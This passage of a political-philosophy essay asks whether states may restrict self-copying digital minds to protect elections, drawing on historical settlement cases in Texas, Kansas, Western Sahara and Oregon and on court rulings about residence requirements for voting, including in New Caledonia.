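Whether Carnes's reply covers digital minds made inside a community depends on who makes them and why. Schwitzgebel imagines two adult AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, who create an infant AI together. Its initial parameters blend theirs, and it matures slowly in their care. If Shriya and Alaleh are members of the community, Carnes has good reason to protect their child, because they have the same interest in raising a family as human parents, including human parents who raise a digital child. So Carnes's reply does not justify treating digital minds as immigrants merely because they are digital.

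The company in the imagined state creates copies to get a tax cut, not to raise a family. The copies are adults from the start, and the company might happily consent to their removal the day after the election. Carnes also protects procreation only where it doesn't burden other people disproportionately, and he sets aside cases such as severe overpopulation. A million extra voters in one autumn would heavily burden everyone else, so his reply gives the company no right to have its copies admitted.

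Basing citizenship on the maker's interest in family life gives the copies no claim of their own either. Emma, the imaginary AI whose company keeps her from developing political views, has a maker who does not want to share citizenship with her. On this basis she would have no claim, however long she had lived in the community. Anyone who thinks Emma has full moral standing should find this at least as troubling as the case of the unwanted baby.

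Minds that copy themselves are harder to classify. If Shriya duplicates herself, the duplicate needs no upbringing. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from infants, through ready-made toddlers and adolescents, to duplicates. Carnes's argument seems to get weaker toward the duplicate end, since a parent has less raising left to do.

Ferracioli (2018), in *Citizenship for Children*, gives a rival reply based on the child's interests. Meijers describes her as arguing that children are entitled to effective paternalism, which parents and the state can provide only by working together, and that a state therefore owes citizenship to the children who live in its territory. He objects that she assumes the child has a right to stay, which is what needs proving. Her reply could cover a digital infant, but not an adult copy, which needs no paternalism. An adult copy's claim to citizenship would have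 to rest on the principle that democracies may not keep permanent residents as non-citizens, which also protects immigrants.

### Fear of another group's birth rate

Human groups have often feared that a rival group would outnumber them by having more children. Lebanon's last official census, held in 1932 under French rule, showed a narrow Christian majority. After independence, Lebanese politicians gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims, and by convention the president was always a Maronite Christian. Over the following decades, Muslims had more children on average and many Christians emigrated. No government held a new census, because it would have threatened this arrangement. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end a long civil war, divided the seats equally without a new census.

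Lebanon's leaders protected their groups' shares of power by fixing how many seats each group held and avoiding a census, without limiting family size. This was unfair to voters, because the weight of a vote depended partly on religion, but it was much less intrusive than what officials did in Myanmar. In 2013 the authorities in Rakhine State reaffirmed a two-child limit for Rohingya Muslims in two townships, citing the growth of the Muslim population. Human rights organisations condemned the limit, and Aung San Suu Kyi, then the opposition leader, called it discriminatory. The officials feared being outnumbered in general, not only in elections, but a limit with a purely electoral purpose would hardly have been better.

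Only some of the reasons for condemning limits on births apply to digital minds. Enforcing a limit on births means controlling people's bodies, often women's. Meijers points out that some ways of influencing birth rates, such as improving the position of girls and women, are harmless, but coercion is not. This objection does not apply to a rule about what a company may run on its servers, because enforcing that rule does not involve controlling anyone's body.

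A state that limits births in only one group also tells the group's existing members that it wants fewer people like them. Blake makes this point about racist immigration policies. This objection to limits would apply once a community had digital citizens. If humans could have as many children as they liked and digital citizens could have none, the digital citizens would have good reason to feel like second-class members.

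A third reason is that limiting births to win elections treats a baby as a future vote for another party, and children often don't vote as expected. Meijers suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that changes from within a society, such as secularisation and new attitudes to same-sex marriage, can alter its culture more than waves of migration. He also notes that states do not refuse citizenship to babies who seem statistically likely to reject the country's public values. Instead, states try to teach them those values at school. A new copy's vote is easier to predict than a child's, at least at first, because the copy's original already has opinions.

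Births change an electorate slowly. If a group makes up 40% of the population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, it takes about forty years to reach half, which gives other parties plenty of time to win over some of its members.

### Babies from a reactor

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a reactor that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. The example suggests that the case against limiting births depends partly on births being slow. At one baby every five minutes, a single household could have about 105,000 children a year. To stop people from making children they could not support, they suggest that a society might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or issue a limited number of reproductive permits. It would be hard to call such rules persecution if they applied to everyone.

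However, the reactor mainly threatens public budgets, because its babies can't vote for eighteen years. Shulman and Bostrom's other example, in which adults duplicate themselves, is the one that threatens elections. A bond would deal with the budget problem but not the election problem, since a company would pay it if it expected a large enough tax cut. Together, the examples show that a right to reproduce need not include a right to reproduce at any speed, but they don't show that a majority may limit births whenever it expects to lose an election.

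Philosophers have started to debate limits on reproduction for AI systems. Roelofs discusses restricting the reproduction rights of AI persons in an unpublished manuscript, and Schwitzgebel has written an unpublished reply. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel observes that pregnancy is a burden, and that babies are a lot of expensive work and can't have babies of their own for at least another 15 to 20 years. He considers imposing similar burdens and delays on AI persons as one possible solution. This would be part of what he calls a Policy of Humanlike Design, under which designers give AI systems reproductive lives that fit existing institutions. He concedes that the AI persons might find the policy needlessly restrictive.

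Schwitzgebel has suggested a lottery for rights that are hard to grant in fractions, such as the right to reproduce, among systems that might be persons. He doesn't think this would solve the problem, because any systems that deserved equality would still be seriously oppressed.

It matters whether a limit on reproduction is designed into a mind or imposed after the mind exists. A mind designed to take twenty years to raise a child, and content with that, has little to complain about. But a state that bans copying has to justify the law to any existing mind that wants to copy itself, as well as to that mind's maker.

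### Speed, cost, maturity and loyalty

Copying differs from human birth in speed, cost, the newcomer's maturity, and how far the maker can decide what the newcomer wants. Changing these features one at a time in the imagined state shows which of them matter.

Low cost by itself matters least. If raising a child became free but still took eighteen years, people might have larger families, but nobody would propose limiting births to protect elections. Cheap copying is dangerous mainly because it allows fast copying and lets the richest buyer pay for the most voters.

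Creating many minds quickly would be more of a problem for schools than for elections if the minds still had to grow up. If the company had started a million digital infants who needed eighteen years to mature, the state would have been warned several elections in advance, and infants raised among other people would probably have formed opinions that the company could not predict. Creating minds as adults would not be very alarming either if it happened slowly. If each resident could make only one adult copy in a lifetime, the copies could vote immediately, but few would arrive in any one year.

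Digital minds could be copied quickly and be mature from the start, a combination human birth has never had. Both speed and maturity are needed to produce a new majority between two elections. Maturity also increases speed, because an adult copy can make further copies at once. Making each copy wait eighteen years to vote would therefore delay the new majority but not prevent it. If present members have a claim to gradual change, that is a good reason to slow copying even when the minds are sincere and nobody is trying to rig anything. The same reason would apply to humans who could duplicate themselves.

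A separate problem is that digital minds could be designed to be loyal. Human parents try to pass on their politics, and liberals mostly let them, partly because it often fails. Shulman and Bostrom note that genetically engineering a child's dispositions would be more controversial than teaching, because it bypasses the child's own mind. They see two differences with digital minds. Programmers may have no natural default, so they have to choose some preferences. Engineered preferences might also conflict with deeper ones in a human, but it may be possible to build a digital mind without that conflict.

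These are reasonable points about whether the design wrongs the mind, but they don't answer the other voters' concern, because the maker has still chosen the copy's vote in advance. A few thousand such votes could decide a close election, so designed loyalty can justify restrictions even when copying is fairly slow. It gives no reason to restrict a digital child who grows up at a human pace and whose parents don't interfere with its politics. A state that forbade its digital citizens to have such children in order to preserve a human majority would be acting much like the officials in Rakhine.

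## Historical cases of settlement used to gain political control

The officials in Rakhine limited births to prevent a takeover that nobody seemed to be organising. In other places, people have changed who governed, or tried to, by moving there or sending others. Armed force, fraud, government backing or refusal to obey existing laws also played a part in every case, but the outvoting argument is only about numbers.

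### Mexican Texas, 1821 to 1836

Mexico encouraged Americans to settle in Texas, then came to fear them. When Mexico became independent from Spain in 1821, few of its citizens lived in Texas, and Native nations such as the Comanche controlled most of the land. Mexico sold cheap land to Americans partly because it wanted a buffer of settlers there, according to an Austin Community College history of the period. Land agents such as Stephen F. Austin recruited families, who had to accept Mexican citizenship and, at least in name, Catholicism. In 1828 General Manuel de Mier y Terán inspected the region and reported that foreigners around the eastern town of Nacogdoches outnumbered Mexicans ten to one.

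His recommendations led to the law of 6 April 1830. According to the East Texas Historical Association's *The Law of April 6, 1830* (2024), the law offered money to colonists from Europe and the Mexican interior, provided for forts and customs houses, and in practice ended legal immigration from the United States. Mexico was therefore trying to outnumber the Americans already there as well as keep more from coming.

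The law attracted few Mexicans or Europeans, and Americans kept crossing the border illegally. In a letter to Henry Austin of 1 June 1830, Austin called the law impolitic because it would alienate colonists loyal to Mexico, and predicted that it would be a dead letter in his own colony. He was not neutral, since he made his living from immigration, but settlers did keep coming. The Mexican congress repealed the ban in 1833. In 1836 a US agent, Henry Morfit, estimated that Texas had about 30,000 Anglo-Americans, 5,000 enslaved people, 3,500 Mexicans and 14,000 Native Americans.

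War broke out in Texas in 1835, as President Antonio López de Santa Anna and his allies were replacing Mexico's federal system with rule from the capital. Other parts of Mexico also resisted, including Zacatecas, which had hardly any American settlers. Texas declared independence on 2 March 1836 and won the decisive battle in April.

The settlers in Texas gained control without outvoting anybody. Texas was part of a joint state with Coahuila and had only a few seats in its legislature, but the settlers were numerous enough to raise an army, which volunteers from the United States joined. The settlers had spent years evading Mexico's laws against slavery, for instance by making enslaved people sign contracts as lifelong servants. *What the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo Actually Says* (2017) describes the secession as the work of slave-owning immigrants allied with elite Tejanos (Spanish-speaking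 Texans). The new republic's constitution forbade its congress to free slaves, and free Black people needed congress's permission to live there.

A defender of the outvoting argument can reasonably say that Mexico should have limited immigration sooner. But Mexico's response to the settlers may also have helped cause the secession. According to a review in Not Even Past of the historian Andrew Torget's work, the political balance in Texas collapsed once Mexico City's elites decided they were losing the north and sent the army to remove the settlers. It is hard to tell from one case whether stricter immigration limits or a gentler government would have kept Texas in Mexico.

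### Kansas, 1855

In 1854 the US Congress let the settlers of the new Kansas Territory decide whether to allow slavery there. Moving to Kansas became a way to influence the national dispute over slavery, and both sides organised. The New England Emigrant Aid Company helped antislavery settlers move there. Secret societies called Blue Lodges, in the neighbouring slave state of Missouri, prepared to send voters into Kansas.

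A census of Kansas Territory in early 1855 found 2,905 eligible voters. On 30 March, about 6,300 people voted for a territorial legislature, more than twice the number eligible. Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas* records that the first district had 97 voters in the census, but 142 people voted there, 120 of them for the proslavery candidate. A history in the Kansas Collection describes armed companies of Missourians arriving with tents and provisions, and intimidating residents so badly that they cast only 1,410 legal votes in the whole territory.

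Not all the Missourians considered this fraud. Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855* notes that the two sides were arguing over the eligibility of Missouri residents before anybody voted. But a contemporary letter on KSGenWeb reports that the visitors came only to vote and then went home, which makes it difficult to call them residents. The same page treats the Missourians' countercharge, that the Emigrant Aid Company was importing voters too, as plausible. The company did sponsor newcomers for a political purpose, but many of its settlers built houses and stayed, so they had to live under the laws they voted for.

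Governor Andrew Reeder ordered new elections in some districts, but proslavery members kept their majority. When the legislature met in July, it expelled the antislavery members who had won seats, according to *1855 Kansas Territory elections*. It then criminalized denying in print that people had the right to hold slaves in Kansas. Antislavery settlers adopted a rival constitution in December, and several years of violence followed.

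Antislavery settlers kept arriving, and by the end of 1857 they had won control of the legislature. In 1859 voters adopted an antislavery constitution, and Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861. So newcomers twice changed who governed Kansas, first through fraud and intimidation, and later mainly by living there in larger numbers. Few people now think the second change wronged the proslavery settlers. But both groups had settled on land the US government had promised to the Shawnee, the Delaware and other Native nations, and neither gave those nations a say.

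Enforcing an ordinary residence rule, with adequate protection at the polls, would have stopped the Missourians and would not have required a right to exclude immigrants.

### Western Sahara, 1975 to 2026

Morocco moved into Western Sahara in 1975, as Spain was preparing to give up the colony. The last Spanish census, the year before, had counted about 74,000 indigenous Sahrawi. Nearly half of the Sahrawi population fled. *Moroccan Settlers in Western Sahara* (2012) estimates that Morocco has since encouraged between 200,000 and 300,000 of its citizens to settle there, and that the settlers are now a majority.

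In 1988 Morocco and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, accepted a UN plan for a referendum on whether the territory should become independent or join Morocco. Human Rights Watch's *Western Sahara Peoples' Self-Determination at Risk* (2026) quotes the original rule, under which every Saharan counted in the 1974 census and aged at least 18 could vote. The rule would have excluded most settlers. But Morocco put forward large numbers of other applicants, and diplomats complained to Inter Press Service that these applicants would leave Sahrawi voters outnumbered from the start.

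The UN mission in Western Sahara, MINURSO, began identifying voters in 1994 and took more than five years. According to MINURSO's *History*, it found 84,251 of the first 147,249 applicants eligible and received 79,000 appeals. It then interviewed 51,220 people from three disputed tribal groupings and accepted only 2,130, about 4%. A UN report from late 1999 shows that most of the disputed applicants interviewed by then were in Morocco. MERIP's *UN Impasse in the Western Sahara* (1996) cites evidence that Morocco had intimidated Sahrawi leaders who were helping to identify voters. By 2000 the mission had finished its interviews, but the two sides still disagreed about the appeals and how refugees would return.

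In 2003 the UN proposed letting the settlers vote as well. Polisario accepted, but Morocco refused, even though its settlers would have been the majority. *Moroccan Settlers in Western Sahara* suggests a possible reason: many of the settlers may be ethnically Sahrawi. If so, Morocco could not count on their votes. This is only a hypothesis, and Morocco may instead have been unwilling to risk any vote on independence. MERIP's *How the Fishing Industry Strengthened Morocco's Occupation of Western Sahara* (2022) gives other evidence that the settlers' loyalty was not automatic. It reports that they felt marginalised until the government introduced a new housing policy in 2010.

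The referendum in Western Sahara has never taken place. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch points out that the resolution does not define the people of Western Sahara. allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026) reports that a year later Russia vetoed an American draft on the UN mission's future, and a Russian draft fell short of the nine votes it needed. The mission's mandate expired on 31 October 2026, after 35 years. Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that Morocco welcomed this and Polisario expressed concern.

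Morocco gained control of Western Sahara by force, and Human Rights Watch finds that it has suppressed opposition by beating, torturing and imprisoning activists. Settlement made it so hard to agree on who could vote that no vote took place, which suited Morocco because it was already in control. The problem has worsened over time, because some settlers have children who have never lived anywhere else. Excluding these children from a vote is harder to justify each year, but including them rewards the occupation. International law tries to prevent this situation by forbidding an occupying power to transfer its civilians into the territory it occupies.

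### Rajneeshpuram, 1984

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch in Oregon and began building a commune called Rajneeshpuram. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* recounts that from 1982 dozens of them moved to nearby Antelope, a town of about forty residents. They took over the council and renamed the town Rajneesh.

The commune also tried to turn the ranch into a city. Oregon's attorney general argued that this was illegal, and earlier court decisions agreed. But The Oregon Encyclopedia notes that the state supreme court ruled the incorporation legal in 1987, after the commune had collapsed. Before the collapse, its leaders had decided to win seats on the three-member board that ran Wasco County. The county had about 12,000 registered voters outside the group, according to the Redmond Spokesman's *Rajneesh occupation of Central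 Oregon*.

In September 1984 the commune started busing in homeless people from across the United States under a programme called Share-A-Home, which offered free food and lodging. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* puts the cost at more than $1 million and the peak number of guests at perhaps 3,500. Some guests said the commune withheld food, clothing or bedding from people who would not register to vote. On 21 September, after one of the leaders berated the guests at a mass meeting, 225 of them crowded into a bus depot to leave. The next day the commune stopped promising new arrivals a ticket home.

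In response, one organiser among the Rajneesh commune's opponents wanted several thousand people from around Oregon to register in Wasco County, even though state officials had warned that this would be illegal, according to the Associated Press' *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984). The Associated Press' *Wasco clerk rejects new voters* (1984) reported that on 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, announced that she would reject every new registration until after the election. *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (Berns, 1984) reported that the state then planned to hire 50 lawyers to examine applications.

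The commune handed in more than 3,000 registration cards. About 200 people came to the first hearing, and officials accepted 14. Nobody from the commune came to the second. Only 249 of its residents voted on election day, almost none of them in the county races. Nearly all the homeless guests had left by the end of the year. The Salvation Army said it had spent over $100,000 on food, housing and tickets for people the commune had abandoned in nearby towns.

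The commune probably did not have enough people to outvote the rest of the county. The Redmond Spokesman estimates that the population of its two towns rose to over 7,000, so even if all of them had voted, many of the county's other 12,000 people would have had to stay at home for the commune to win. In September, members of the commune put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to test a way of keeping people from voting in November, and more than 700 people fell ill.

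Antelope is the closest of these examples to a takeover by numbers alone, since the newcomers lived in the town and won its elections. But in 1984 their police went to the home of a resident who had picketed against them and arrested him on a charge that the district attorney quickly rejected. A right to exclude newcomers might have protected the forty residents, but so might tighter limits on town police.

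### Guillery on settlement without a right to exclude

Many people think colonial settlement was wrong in itself, apart from the killing and theft that went with it. Guillery (2023), in *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude*, denies that this would show the earlier inhabitants had a right to keep settlers out. If they did have such a right, people who make the outvoting argument could appeal to it.

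His argument begins with what he calls orientation, the practical understanding people need to find their way around their surroundings. Someone who moves abroad may not know how to buy food, what counts as rude, or whom to trust. People rely on fairly stable social practices for this knowledge, and he argues that without enough orientation they can hardly act at all. He concludes that they have a right against changes that are large, broad and rapid enough to disorient them severely. Ordinary cultural change does not violate this right, and nobody has a right to preserve an unjust practice.

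Settlers can violate this right without attacking anyone. Fenced farms may make hunting impossible, and settlement on the American plains drove away the buffalo that Native peoples depended on. Guillery also discusses Hawaii, where settlers made up 55% of the population by 1890, eight years before formal annexation. Foreign influence had helped to privatise land there, which he thinks disoriented many Hawaiians, although he admits the evidence about ordinary people is limited.

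The inhabitants' right to stability does not give them control over who enters, and settlers who adopt local practices do not violate it. The right is also fairly weak. If outsiders must settle somewhere to survive, their interest counts as much as the inhabitants', and being there first makes no moral difference. Even when settling is wrong, it does not follow that anyone may prevent it by force. Breaking a promise is usually wrong too, but people are not usually entitled to force each other to keep promises.

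According to Guillery, who opposes their views, Margaret Moore and Anna Stilz think people have a claim to some control over the places where they live. People make plans that depend on a particular place, such as farming a valley or worshipping at a shrine, and they can't carry out those plans if others may take over the place. On this view, uninvited settlement can violate a right of control, and that right helps justify a right to exclude. Moore gives communities fairly wide discretion in using the right to exclude. Stilz thinks excluding harmless immigrants is unjust, even though the decision belongs to the community. *Settlement and the Right to Exclude* argues similarly that free movement is justifiable only if people may exclude colonial settlers, but concedes that deciding who counts as one is tricky.

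Guillery replies that different people's plans often involve the same land, and that arriving first seems a poor reason for one plan to win. This is a fair objection to treating territory like property. But his own account also leaves out the kind of loss that Kansas residents suffered. The Missourians took away their say in making the laws, but the residents kept their farms and were not disoriented, because they knew exactly what was happening.

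A political account explains this better. Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* argues that colonialism is wrong because of the political relationship that colonisers impose, rather than because it violates territorial rights. Gadomski similarly sees self-determination as a claim against hierarchy, so he would ask who holds power over whom. In Kansas, armed outsiders ruled over residents. The answer in Texas reflects less well on Mexico, because its government had used settlers as a buffer against Native nations that were there before either Mexico or the settlers. Settlers may have wronged those nations badly without violating any right of the government in Mexico City.

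On the political account, newcomers do wrong if they use their numbers to subordinate other people, but not merely by becoming numerous or even a majority. Someone who holds this account can therefore condemn how the commune governed Antelope without condemning its members for moving there.

### Sponsored copies and independent minds

The company's million copies in the imagined state are much more like the Missourians and the homeless guests in Oregon than like ordinary migrants, because somebody brought them in for one election and may have no use for them afterwards. If the company switched the copies off in December, they would be gone soon after the vote, like the voters who returned to Missouri, but the copies would have no home to return to.

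The Oregon case also shows that sponsored newcomers can be victims. The commune lured homeless people from across the country, pressed them to register to vote and then left many of them stranded. If a state responded to the company by deleting its copies, it would punish the minds that had the least say in the scheme. It would be fairer to make the company pay for the copies' upkeep and to keep it from profiting from their votes.

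Oregon's remedy would be difficult to scale up. At the rate of 50 lawyers for 3,000 applicants, hearings for a million copies would require about 17,000 lawyers. The hearings might not disqualify the copies anyway. Officials had good reason to doubt that the homeless guests were residents, because many left within weeks. But a copy could honestly say that it lived in the state, meant to stay and supported the tax cut, because the company had copied a mind with those views. Residence rules would therefore not be enough to stop the copies, though they would have been enough in Kansas.

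Copies could also be more dependable than any human bloc. The commune could not stop its guests from leaving, and Morocco apparently did not trust its own settlers with a vote. If a company can choose what its copies want, it doesn't have to worry that they will leave or vote against it, so the historical cases may understate the danger.

Digital minds with independent aims, like the second million who want to cut pensions, would be more like the families who moved to Kansas to farm if they kept living in the community and accepted its laws. If they eventually won an election, the losers would have no more grounds for complaint than the proslavery settlers had in 1859. A sponsor's involvement doesn't by itself give the losers a fair complaint, since the Emigrant Aid Company also sponsored settlers. It matters more whether the newcomers can disagree with the sponsor and will have to live with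 the result.

Guillery's argument would still justify some protection for humans against a sudden influx of digital minds. They need little land, but millions of them could quickly change how people work, talk and make friends, which could be disorienting even if no digital mind voted. But minds already running may have a strong interest in continuing to run, and that interest could outweigh the humans' interest in stability. His argument therefore supports slowing the creation of new minds more than restricting existing ones.

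### The bias in these cases, and the uses of fear

Cases like these can't show how likely a takeover is, because historians study settlement as a takeover only when somebody attempted or feared one. In 1850 most people in Milwaukee were foreign-born, but the city rarely appears in lists of places that newcomers seized. A fair estimate would need to include all the towns like Milwaukee. The four cases can show how takeovers work, and that settlers usually needed more than numbers to gain control.

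These cases also show that real attempts to gain control through settlement can lead to unfair responses. The clerk in Wasco County had good reason to suspect fraud, but her blanket rejection also covered anyone who had honestly moved there that autumn. The proslavery legislature in Kansas, which had itself gained power through a takeover, expelled opponents and punished dissent to protect its position.

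Fear of a political takeover can do much more harm when nobody is plotting one. In the early 1990s Bhutan drove out around 100,000 Nepali speakers, many from families that had lived there for generations. Its rulers had watched a Nepali-speaking majority help to end the monarchy in neighbouring Sikkim, which India absorbed in 1975, and feared the same would happen to them. Sikkim was a real precedent, but it didn't show that the people Bhutan expelled were planning anything.

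Officials in Oregon could cite chartered buses, thousands of registration cards and guests who said they had been pressured to register. A government that wants to restrict digital minds because someone is copying them to gain votes should have to produce similar evidence, such as records of who paid for the computers and what instructions the copies received.

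## How courts and treaties have treated voting limits on newcomers

The clerk in Wasco County turned away new voters for a few weeks because she suspected a plot. Texas put a similar restriction in its constitution without suspecting a plot, and judges later struck it down. Yet international bodies have let France keep settled residents off an electoral roll for ten or twenty years, for much the same reason Texas gave.

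### Soldiers in Texas and a professor in Tennessee

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Carrington v. Rash* (1965) concerned an army sergeant who had enlisted in Alabama and moved to Texas in 1962. He had bought a house in El Paso, where he lived with his wife and two children, ran a small business and paid property taxes. Texas conceded that he meant to stay for good and that he could have voted if he had been a civilian. But the state constitution barred anyone who moved to Texas during military service from voting there until they left the forces.

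Texas relied partly on a version of the outvoting argument, fearing that soldiers from a large base would take over a small town at the polls. It argued that a commander who disliked the local police or schools might sway his men's votes, and that soldiers with no stake in the area's future might vote down taxes and bond issues. The Court replied that Texas could require genuine residence, but that "fencing out" part of the population because of how they might vote was unconstitutional. It noted that officials already decided case by case whether students and hospital patients were real residents, and could do the same for soldiers.

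Justice Harlan dissented. He thought the constitutional guarantee of equal protection did not apply to voter qualifications at all, and that Texas could reasonably keep military voting strength out of civilian politics. He also cited Texas history. In July 1836, volunteers recruited in the United States after Texas had won its decisive battle against Mexico sent an officer to arrest the new republic's president. The following year, Texas barred regular soldiers from voting. The mutiny is poor evidence for a voting ban, though, because the volunteers threatened the government by armed force rather than by voting.

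The commander in this argument is like the company in the imagined state, but he has much less control, because soldiers vote in secret and can ignore his politics. *Carrington* would clearly protect the second million digital minds, who hold varied views and want to cut pensions, if the law recognised them as citizens and residents. It might also protect the company's copies, because they sincerely support the tax cut and the Court gave no test for telling a sincere vote from one that somebody else has manufactured.

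James Blumstein, a law professor, moved to Nashville in June 1970 and tried to register to vote on 1 July, but Tennessee required a year's residence in the state and three months in the county. In *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needed a compelling reason to make genuine residents wait, and that Tennessee had none. It thought 30 days was ample for checking registrations, and that criminal penalties could deal with fraud.

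Tennessee also claimed that the wait produced voters who knew local affairs and shared the community's interests. The Court replied that many lifelong residents vote despite knowing little about the issues, and that people said to lack a common interest may only have a different one. Tennessee warned in its brief that students and soldiers could "completely dominate" elections in some places, then move on and leave permanent residents to live with the results. The Court quoted this passage as a sign that the state might have an impermissible purpose. It also noted that Tennessee had held several elections since a lower court ruled against the waiting periods, and had offered no specific evidence of fraud or of people moving in to sway a vote.

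Both rulings assume that newcomers arrive at a human pace. The Court noted in *Dunn* that about 3.3% of Americans moved to another state each year between 1947 and 1970, a rate that would rarely change who governed a whole state. In the imagined state, the company's copies started running in September, so most or all of them could have met a 30-day rule by November.

The sergeant and the professor were also American citizens moving within their own country, and the Court relied in *Dunn* on the right to travel between states. Foreigners get much less protection. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and foreigners usually have to live in the United States as permanent residents for five years before they can apply for citizenship, or three if they are married to a citizen. American law therefore lets the country deny the vote to newcomers from abroad, though it doesn't let Tennessee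 deny it to newcomers from Ohio. Neither ruling helps decide which kind of newcomer a new digital mind resembles.

### New Caledonia's restricted electorate

France colonised New Caledonia, a group of islands in the south-west Pacific, in 1853. By the late 1990s the indigenous Kanak people were about 44% of its 197,000 inhabitants. Their minority status was partly deliberate. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that encouraging immigration from France and its other territories could prevent an indigenous nationalist claim. The French state had therefore sponsored many of the newcomers, whether or not they knew it.

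Supporters and opponents of independence fought each other in New Caledonia in the 1980s. Most Kanak boycotted a 1987 referendum in which voters needed only three years' residence. Independence lost overwhelmingly, and more violence followed. In 1998 France signed the Nouméa Accord with the main independence movement, the FLNKS, and the main party opposed to independence. The United Nations (2001) described a plan for France to hand over powers gradually for 15 to 20 years before the territory voted on its final status.

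The signatories agreed to restrict who could vote in the meantime. The length of residence depended on the ballot:

| Ballot | Residence required |
|---|---|
| 1998 referendum on the Accord | Ten years |
| Later referendums on independence | Twenty years by the end of 2014, unless the voter had another recognised tie |
| Provincial elections from 1999 | Ten years |
| Provincial elections after the 2007 amendment | Ten years, with arrival by November 1998 |
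| French national, European and municipal elections | Ordinary French rules |

People could also qualify to vote in the independence referendums if they had been eligible to vote in 1998, or if they were born in New Caledonia and had their main interests there. For provincial elections, people who came of age later could qualify through a parent. These elections determine who sits in the territory's Congress, which makes local laws.

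### Why two international bodies allowed it

In *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002), twenty-one French citizens living in New Caledonia challenged the referendum rules before the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor a treaty on civil and political rights. At the time of the 1998 vote, the complainants had lived in the territory for three to nine years, and two had been born there. They argued that the two local parties had made a deal at the expense of everyone else, including Polynesian and Asian residents.

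France defended the restriction with an argument similar to Texas's. It said the result should reflect the will of the people "concerned" by New Caledonia's future, and should not be undermined by a mass vote of recent arrivals without strong ties. The Committee accepted this. It read the right to vote in light of the treaty's protection of self-determination, and found that residence, birth and family ties were objective measures of a person's connection to the territory. It was not persuaded that the 1998 rule discriminated by ethnic origin, since the same ten-year residence requirement applied to everybody.

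But the Committee called the criteria reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely" to ballots in a self-determination process. It noted that the excluded residents could still vote in general elections, and that 20 of the 21 complainants would qualify for the later referendums if they stayed. The 1998 rule had excluded only about 7.5% of voters.

Three years later, in *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered provincial elections. The state had posted Bruno Py, a law lecturer, to Nouméa, the capital, in 1995. His job required him to live there, but he could not vote for Congress, which could pass laws carrying prison sentences. The European Court agreed that Congress was a legislature, so the right to free elections applied to it. It observed that the ten-year wait to vote equalled two full terms of Congress and "might appear disproportionate". In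 an earlier case from northern Italy, the former European Commission of Human Rights had accepted a four-year wait.

France won anyway, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for compelling "local requirements" in overseas territories. Without that clause, Py might well have won. The Court found that the residence rule had helped to end a bloody conflict, and that the system was provisional, a stage on the way to self-determination.

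The Court did not really answer another of his arguments. The UN Committee had approved voting restrictions for referendums on the territory's future, stressing that they did not affect other elections. The European Court cited that conclusion to support a restriction on voting for an ordinary legislature. Someone can accept that only people with long-standing ties to a country should decide whether it becomes independent, and still object to those people alone deciding its taxes for years.

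### Unrest in 2024 and deadlock in 2026

France then made the rule stricter than the one the European Court had approved. Marleen Kappé recounts that a constitutional amendment froze the provincial electorate in 2007, so people who had arrived after November 1998 could never qualify by living there. The excluded share of voters rose from about 7.5% in 1999 to nearly a fifth in 2023.

Voters rejected independence in 2018, 2020 and 2021, though most independence supporters boycotted the last referendum. The French government argued that the transition was over and proposed letting people who had lived in New Caledonia for at least ten years vote in provincial elections. This would have largely restored the rule at issue in *Py*, but many Kanak saw it as a plan to dilute their votes. Riots broke out in May 2024 as the National Assembly was debating the change. *French Constitutional Council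 approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* (Decloitre, 2026) reports that the riots led to 14 deaths, more than two billion euros in damage and a fall of about 13.5% in the territory's output. That October, the French prime minister said the reform would not go ahead (PINA, *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead*, 2024).

In July 2025, negotiators from both camps signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality, and opened provincial elections to more long-term residents. The FLNKS disowned the deal the following month. In September, an association of excluded residents, who complained that they paid taxes but had no vote, failed to overturn the frozen roll in court. RNZ (2025) reported that officials had originally described the restrictions as "transitory". Further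 talks in early 2026 added to the Bougival deal, but by June the latest version had also been rejected (Wilson, 2026, *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France*).

The French parliament did make one change to the roll, in May 2026, when it admitted people born in New Caledonia who had not previously qualified. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) reports that 10,519 of them joined in time for the June elections. France's Constitutional Council approved the change, reasoning that birth in the territory indicates a lasting connection with it. Decloitre reports that parliament refused to add about 1,700 husbands, wives and civil partners of qualified voters. In effect, parliament admitted newcomers by birth but not people who had moved there and married locals. Emmanuel Tjibaou, who represents the FLNKS in the French parliament, insisted that nobody could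 change the roll without the agreement of the colonised people, but a leader of a more moderate pro-independence group called the change wise.

In July, parties opposed to independence formed a majority with Éveil océanien, a party rooted among migrants from Wallis and Futuna. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Comment l'Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord* (2026) describes how the partners set aside their differences over the territory's status. Éveil océanien has also worked with the independence camp, so one community of newcomers has been a swing vote rather than a reliable bloc for France.

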